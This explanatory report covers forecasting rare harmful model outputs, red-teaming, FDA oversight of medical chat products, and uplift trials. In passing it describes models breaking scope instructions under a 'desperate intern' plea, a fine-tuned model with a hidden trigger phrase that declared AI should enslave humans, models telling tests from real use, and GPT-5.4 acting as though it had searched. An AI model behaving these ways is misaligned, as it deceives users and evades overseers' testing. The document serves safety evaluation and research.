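Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic, and the team removed those that already contained the key part of the answer. To save computing power, they usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities instead of generating thousands of answers. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk from any single query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

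For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test set, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Result | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
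| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line fit was within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below two percentage points. The lower share of underestimates is an advantage, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

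There are many ways to word a harmful answer, so the probability of one specific sentence understates the danger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. When every test query had an elicitation probability below 50% but a later query exceeded 50%, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

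The method also worked for ordinary uses. Developers often give a model standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and some instructions might make harmful choices more likely. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or resisting shutdown. The method's average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half that of the baseline. However, a model may act differently in real work than it does when choosing between two options.

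The largest simulated deployment in these experiments had 500,000 queries, far short of a billion. Jones and colleagues expect that developers could extrapolate much further, but nobody has tested the forecasts at that scale.

### Failures that are missing from the test set

The line reflects only the kinds of failure that the test queries come close to producing. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the case where a small group of queries behaves differently from the rest. Suppose 0.15% of queries belong to a dangerous group. A test of 100 queries misses the group entirely 86% of the time, while 2,000 queries in use will include at least one dangerous query 95% of the time. A forecast from the harmless queries can then be far too low, and the developer could not tell this from the test results.

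Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method tends to overestimate risk when no such group exists, because ten points drawn at random give an imperfect line. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. The two errors have opposite effects on the forecast, and a developer cannot tell from the test set which is larger.

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to real data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using measures such as answer length and toxicity. The forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on another.

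The researchers also tried to make a model's failures easier to forecast. They trained a small model to keep a password secret and to have its riskier queries fall on a straight line when plotted. The squared forecast error dropped by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became much rarer. For a model 13 times larger, the error fell by a factor of only 1.4, partly because the forecasts for that model were already better.

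Rewording a query can be enough to make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one abusive request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test that uses only one wording of each question can therefore miss failures that ordinary users would run into.

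### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Forecasts also need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of them got at least one harmful answer.

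To avoid this much sampling, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers commoner, then corrected for the change. The method is importance sampling. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is the average, over k answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, of

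h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the answer under the original and altered models. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk among rewordings they had held back. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the held-back set was little more than twice the size of the test set and both contained rewordings of the same requests. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have, and it relies on another model to classify answers as harmful or harmless.

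In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. They repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the failure, and track the probabilities as they do so.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. The method breaks the event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten gets a long answer, one in ten of those gets a very long answer, and one in ten of those gets an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that passed the previous stage. It estimated the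 probability of wastefully long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models fairly but not to estimate how often users will see the failure.

The best estimate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating the probability of outputs that very small models produce between one time in 100,000 and one in a billion. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the cautious method, even though it would raise more false alarms.

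### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make test queries more realistic by taking them from users' earlier conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed information that identified users. They cut off each conversation after a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used another model to check that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

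The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

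Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 11 of 20 categories. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replaying conversations also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

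Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also become less representative as people's requests change, and they contain few requests that would use a new tool or ability.

### Searching for failures by red-teaming

People who want a harmful answer choose their queries deliberately rather than at random. If a model refuses, they can reword the request, keep what works and share it with others. The queries then shift towards those most likely to cause a failure, so an estimate based on earlier queries may be far too low. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such a shift.

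Red-teaming imitates this kind of search. Human testers try different approaches and build on the ones that come closest to working. In an automated version, one model writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third scores the answers. The program then varies the highest-scoring prompts and tries again. This can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, such as those that require an unusual combination of instructions.

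A reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but finding it does not show how often users will encounter it. Eshra and colleagues note that red-teaming loses this information because it deliberately favours prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues add that it may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss important ones because the search started in the wrong place. A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures is therefore evidence about the searches the testers tried, and the rule of three does not apply to it.

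Testers can combine the two approaches. When red-teaming finds a new kind of failure, they can add similar queries to the test set and estimate how common the failure is in real conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling.

Forecasts can also help testers decide how to search for rare failures. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer, better ones with an expensive model. They used small samples from each model to forecast which would find the query with the highest elicitation probability for the same cost. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the highest probabilities found by the two models differed by more than a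 factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

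## Holding a general model to one purpose: the medical test case

Testing can show how often a general-purpose model fails. A company that builds a product on such a model can also try to hold it to one purpose, so it has fewer ways to fail.

Fine-tuning alone did not hold AI Dungeon, the fantasy game built on GPT-3, to one purpose, because players could still use the model's other abilities. If a player writes that a wizard unrolls a scroll and reads out a recipe for bread, the most likely continuation is the recipe.

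Staying on topic matters much more for a medical product than for a fantasy game, because safety law in medicine depends on what a product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and reviews many of them for a stated use before they go on sale. Companies have tried several ways to keep a chat model to a stated use, and some work much better than others.

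### Intended use

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device partly by its purpose. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. An app that uses a phone's camera to look for skin cancer is probably a medical device, even though the camera itself is not.

A product's intended use depends on more than its maker's description. A federal regulation, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), equates intended use with the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements and other statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that appears in neither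 its labels nor its advertisements.

The regulation makes an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised. If a company knows that doctors use such a device for an unapproved purpose, that knowledge alone does not make the purpose an intended use.

For a task-specific system, the intended use determines what the regulator examines. A program that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate has known inputs, a known group of patients and an outcome that someone can check. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, acknowledged that generative AI, which produces new text or images, fits this approach less well. If a device's model can do varied tasks, the limits of its output are uncertain, and the FDA may struggle to confirm the bounds of the intended use. Without a well-defined use, it is also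 hard to decide how risky the device is and which rules apply.

The same briefing noted that developers do not generally intend general-purpose models to be medical devices. Usually a different company adapts the model for a medical product and has to show that the product is safe. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but the model may change after the review. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a similar difficulty in European device law, where a model's general capabilities conflict with the law's approach to managing risk.

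### When decision support counts as a device

Some software that helps doctors make decisions is not a device at all. Congress excluded it in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of the exclusion. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or measuring equipment.
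2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Small differences can decide whether the FDA regulates a program as a medical device. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that helps a doctor estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if the prediction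 covers the next 24 hours.

The second distinction exists because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets stronger when people have to act quickly.

The rule is stricter for software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers. Such software meets the definition of a device because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. The FDA does not always review it, however, because the agency has separate policies under which it leaves some low-risk patient software alone.

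The maker of a program that lists asthma drugs can design it to stay on one side of these lines, but a chat model can cross them from one message to the next. A doctor might ask it for the current cholesterol guideline, then ask what to do about a patient who has just collapsed.

### Telling the model to stay within the limits

The easiest way to keep a chat model within its permitted use is to instruct it to do so. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this approach on versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. Their prompt told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, so it should support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The prompt also told it to avoid specific directives, especially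 in emergencies.

The researchers wrote scenarios for five settings: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each one, they first asked for advice on preventive care. They then described an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" as a mild attempt to talk the model out of its instructions. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

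The table shows how often the final answer would make the software a medical device, for example by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

| Request | GPT-4, instruction only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, instruction only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

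The models kept to the instruction when little was at stake but often broke it in emergencies, even without any trickery. GPT-4 broke it less often after the intern's plea than before. The 48 examples did not reduce how often the models broke the instruction in emergencies overall. After the plea, GPT-4's rate was lower with the examples than without them, while Llama-3's was much higher.

In four of its answers on preventive care, Llama-3 started to display specific recommendations, which were then replaced with a refusal. This suggests that filtering software outside the model blocked recommendations that the instruction had failed to prevent.

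The samples were small. Llama-3's 52% is 13 answers out of 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 72%, even if the answers were independent. The preventive care tests found no failures, but by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be up to about 12%. Five repeats of five scenarios also give less information than 25 different scenarios would.

A model could break the instruction without harming a patient. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. Some were suitable only for trained clinicians, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, while others were steps any bystander should take, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that obeyed the instruction and omitted these bystander steps could have left the patient worse off.

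However, that judgement is hard to reconcile with part of the published results, which list aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for the allergic reaction, the stroke and the overdose. Aspirin does not treat a severe allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

Both models are now old, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tried every way of prompting. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current products. But the experiment does show that a plainly worded rule, even with dozens of examples, can fail in ordinary use, so a company cannot assume such a rule works without testing it.

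The FDA has since revised the guidance that the researchers used. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new version drops an explicit line about time-critical decisions from the third criterion. But the agency still treats software for such decisions as a device, so the answers in the emergencies would probably be classified the same way today.

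Weissman and colleagues suggested that engineers could look for methods that keep a model's answers flexible but within an approved use. Alternatively, the FDA could create a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to a specific disease or task. They conceded that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety and effectiveness of a product with such a broad purpose.

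### A disclaimer and a fixed algorithm

Two recent products show how differently companies can draw the boundary. OpenAI launched the first, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Users could connect their medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT and ask about their test results, diet or next appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the product should support medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

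Besides adding a disclaimer, OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times. It also tested the model on HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. This work may well have improved the answers, but it did not limit which medical questions people could ask. The product kept health conversations in a separate space with its own memory, which protected users' privacy but did not narrow the model's abilities.

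OpenAI ended even that separation on 23 July, when it released the product widely in the United States, renamed it Health in ChatGPT and moved it into the main chat, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI executives repeated the disclaimer at the launch and said that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

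The second product, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk or type to a language model, but according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor has set. The FDA's decision summary describes the conversation and the clinical calculations as separate services within the software.

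An invented example shows why this separation helps. Suppose a doctor's plan says to raise the nightly dose by 2 units if the patient's morning glucose has been above 130 for three days, but never to go above 40 units. If each reading is a whole number between 20 and 600, there are about 196 million possible sets of three readings for each current dose, and a computer can check them all. The tester can then state that the algorithm never calculates a dose above 40 units, whatever the patient says to the language model.

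The bound covers only the calculation. A language model could still mistake "one fifteen" for "one fifty", tell the patient the wrong number, or give bad advice if the patient mentions chest pain. The company has to deal with these errors in other ways, for example by having the software show the patient the reading and the calculated dose on a screen the model cannot alter.

The FDA could review UpDoc by an ordinary route because so much of it was familiar. A company can get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and UpDoc's makers compared it with d-Nav, an existing insulin system. *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the FDA's public record of the clearance, lists UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. The clearance letter approves a plan that lets the company make certain future changes without a new application. A major change to the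 intended use would need one.

UpDoc's tighter limits also give it a much smaller range of uses. An insulin algorithm can't help someone with a rash, and people who want one place to ask about any symptom will keep using a general chat model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes the clearance as a sign that such products can get through the FDA. The law firm expects clinical AI to keep supporting clinicians instead of making independent decisions, partly because of state laws on who may practise medicine.

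### Whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) that the FDA should judge intended use by more than OpenAI's disclaimer. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, and Martin and Peile expect many to use the health product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. They argue that if the product has no safeguards to prevent this, the omission is a deliberate design choice, and that design is evidence of intent. Just one of its functions can also bring a product under the FDA's authority, so the health product would not be exempt because it also helps with diet plans.

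Martin and Peile add that the product's answers may be more persuasive than a page on a medical website because they draw on the user's own records. They worry most about false reassurance, where someone with a serious illness is told that nothing is wrong and delays treatment. They expect this to happen more often to people who describe their symptoms poorly or can't easily afford a doctor. Trials are needed to determine how patients actually fare with chat models.

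The text of the law gives this argument some support. The exception for unapproved uses covers only products that the FDA has already authorised, and only when health professionals use them in a new way. ChatGPT Health meets neither condition. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA also treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

The argument may also apply too broadly. OpenAI published the number of people who ask ordinary ChatGPT about health, so it knows about that use too. If knowledge and a lack of safeguards were enough to show intent, ChatGPT would be a medical device, and perhaps every other popular chat model would be too. The regulation says only that such circumstances *may* show intent, which leaves room to weigh OpenAI's disclaimer and the product's many uses outside diagnosis, such as comparing insurance plans.

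The case against the health product is stronger than the case against ChatGPT in general, because OpenAI designed the health product to take in medical records and interpret test results. Explaining a result is often close to diagnosing a disease. For example, a user with low iron and a low red-cell count who learns that the two often occur together in anaemia has more or less received a diagnosis.

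Safeguards that block all medical advice would have drawbacks too. They would stop a chat model from telling someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, which is the advice that person most needs. The FDA can also treat a product as a device but choose not to enforce some or all of the rules.

A court may consider the question of safety first. On 22 July 2026, the day before the wider launch, a lawsuit accused OpenAI of giving dangerous medical advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit asked a California court to halt the product until independent auditors could verify that it was safe. Auditors would first have to decide what "safe" means for a product that takes any health question, and calling the product a device would not settle that.

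### A risk grid for open-ended products

The FDA set out some possible answers on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency proposes to judge each function of a product on two scales: how independently the function acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) gives the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though the software only provides words. Among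 functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

Several details bear directly on chat models:

- The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.
- A function for patients may rank higher than the same function for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.
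- Reviewers would look at whole conversations, since one that starts with general information can gradually turn into telling the user what to do.
- Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few.

The first point would weaken a disclaimer considerably. A chat product with many uses would also fall in many places on the grid. Summarising a year of cholesterol results is near the bottom, and answering a question about chest pain in the next message is near the top. If the product accepts both, its maker needs evidence for the riskier use.

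Lenz compares the grid to an established standard for device safety, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, because a mistake is more likely to reach the patient when nobody is checking. Neither of the grid's scales measures how often the software is wrong, though. A company can use the grid to decide how much evidence to collect, but it still has to find the error rate by testing.

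### Examining software like a doctor

For that testing, the FDA drew on how the medical profession tests doctors. It reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on every input, just as no medical school tests a student on every patient they might meet. It suggests checking a range of competencies first, then trying the device in more realistic conditions, and continuing to check it in use.

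The first stage is benchmarking, and the FDA lists ten things that benchmarks might cover. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two test whether performance holds up across different wordings and patient groups, and the last is for agents that plan and carry out several steps. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes an approach in which companies would set the scope, scoring rules, judges and pass marks in advance.

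Scope maintenance, the FDA's term for staying within scope, is the closest match to AI Dungeon's problem. Testers would try to push a device outside its intended use with hostile prompts, instructions hidden in the material it reads, emotional pressure and long conversations that drift. The "desperate intern" is a simple example of emotional pressure. A device would also fail if it refused too much, for example by turning down every difficult question.

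This lets testers measure a product's boundary instead of relying on what its maker declares. The measured boundary is still not an upper bound, because users may think of kinds of pressure that the testers did not apply. With a design like UpDoc's, the limit on the calculated dose would hold even if a user talked the language model into ignoring its instructions, as long as the model could not change the doctor's plan.

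The comparison with doctors has the same weakness as the comparison with learner drivers, because a model may calculate a difficult dose correctly and then miss something any medical student would notice.

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in a clinic. It therefore suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five possible methods:

1. Run the device on records of real patients.
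2. Run it alongside normal care, with its output hidden from the staff. This is known as shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start.

Riskier functions call for more demanding testing methods, and many devices might not need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. Another language model could mark some of the answers if it was independent of both the device's maker and the underlying model's developer.

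The test would cover the finished product, including its instructions, filters and other software, not just the general-purpose model. This would avoid part of the framing trap, because evaluators would examine the product in something like its real setting. It also means that a good result for one product is weak evidence about another built on the same model.

A device maker normally writes down what the product has to do, then derives the pass marks from that. Lenz points out that the FDA does not explain how to write such requirements for software that gives varying output and may keep changing, and argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing.

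### Less certainty before release, more checking after

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of patients, often months before launch, and costs money that a small company may not have. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the model changes.

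When a company builds a medical device on another company's model, the model's developer may update it without the device maker's involvement, and the device may then behave differently than it did in testing. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering a voluntary system in which model developers would give it confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. Innolitics notes that the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to take part.

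Monitoring finds failures only after patients have been exposed to them, and it can miss rare ones. If a product has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one out of every 10,000, that makes about 100 dangerous conversations a month. Clinicians who review 500 conversations chosen at random have only about a 5% chance of seeing one of them. They would do better to concentrate on conversations about chest pain and other high-risk subjects, if the company can identify those conversations.

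Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. The agency has said in guidance on other devices that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to allow this in practice.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, that it does not set out what evidence companies must supply, and that it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The public had until 19 October 2026 to comment on the paper's 26 questions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has moved slowly on AI devices before. The agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance followed only years later. In the meantime it made policy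 through decisions on individual products, so clearances like UpDoc's have more influence than their narrow scope suggests.

Covington also identifies what the FDA left out. The grid does not show how much evidence each position requires or how the positions correspond to the three existing device risk classes. Most importantly for ChatGPT Health, the FDA does not say which functions of a general product count as medical devices. A company that believes its disclaimer keeps it outside the law therefore has no reason to place its product on the grid.

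### Narrow training with broad effects

A company could also try to restrict a model to medicine by fine-tuning it on medical conversations. AI Dungeon showed that fine-tuning can leave a model's other abilities in place. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover.

In "Emergent Misalignment", researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the model supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

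The flawed code alone did not explain the change, because the fine-tuned model did not become hostile when the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Its answers to other questions became harmful only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

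These training examples were deliberately bad, and a company that fine-tunes a model on sound medical advice has no particular reason to expect the same result. But mistakes in its training data could affect the model's answers on subjects far from medicine. Tests limited to the product's intended use would miss these effects, so the company would also have to test the fine-tuned model on non-medical questions.

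## Trials with people: when a capability becomes a harm

Even a thorough test of a medical chat model leaves out the patient. A patient may describe the wrong symptoms, misunderstand a correct answer or ignore it, and might have found the same advice with a search engine. To learn how a model affects people, researchers have to give it to some people and not others, then compare the results.

### How an uplift trial works

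Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In a randomised uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers and randomly divide them into two groups. The treatment group gets the model, usually along with ordinary resources such as the internet, while the control group gets only the ordinary resources. Both groups attempt the same task, and markers score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

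Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. If a company's fastest programmers all use a chat model, they may have been fast before they started using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the main reason to randomise is that decisions about releasing a model depend on what the model causes, which a correlation cannot establish.

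For a task that people either complete or fail, the estimate is a simple difference:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of the treatment group that succeeds and p₀ is the share of the control group. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n]

Suppose each group has 100 people, and 30 in each succeed. The estimated uplift is zero, but the margin of error is almost 13 percentage points, so the model might still raise the success rate by 12 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, which is why small trials that find "no significant difference" often cannot rule out a large uplift.

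A test of the model alone has no user, so it cannot measure p₁, and it does not show how well people do without help. A model with a perfect score provides no uplift on a task that everyone can already do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, with confidence intervals.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Developers set biology thresholds because they worry that a model could help an amateur do dangerous laboratory work, and results like this raised that worry. But answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out.

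*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work, without being taught how to do them.

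The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to a model did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +6. When success is this rare, the ratio of the two rates is more informative. It was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

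Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial on the assumption that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the treatment group would succeed, but the tasks proved far harder. With only 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means much more than a doubling.

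The trial also showed signs of a smaller benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

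*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a smaller laboratory study, argues that such studies should record in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of trying to settle whether uplift occurred. The larger trial partly supports this, because its records of behaviour are more revealing than its main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to estimate the size of the effect, which can't be done from a detailed account of a few volunteers.

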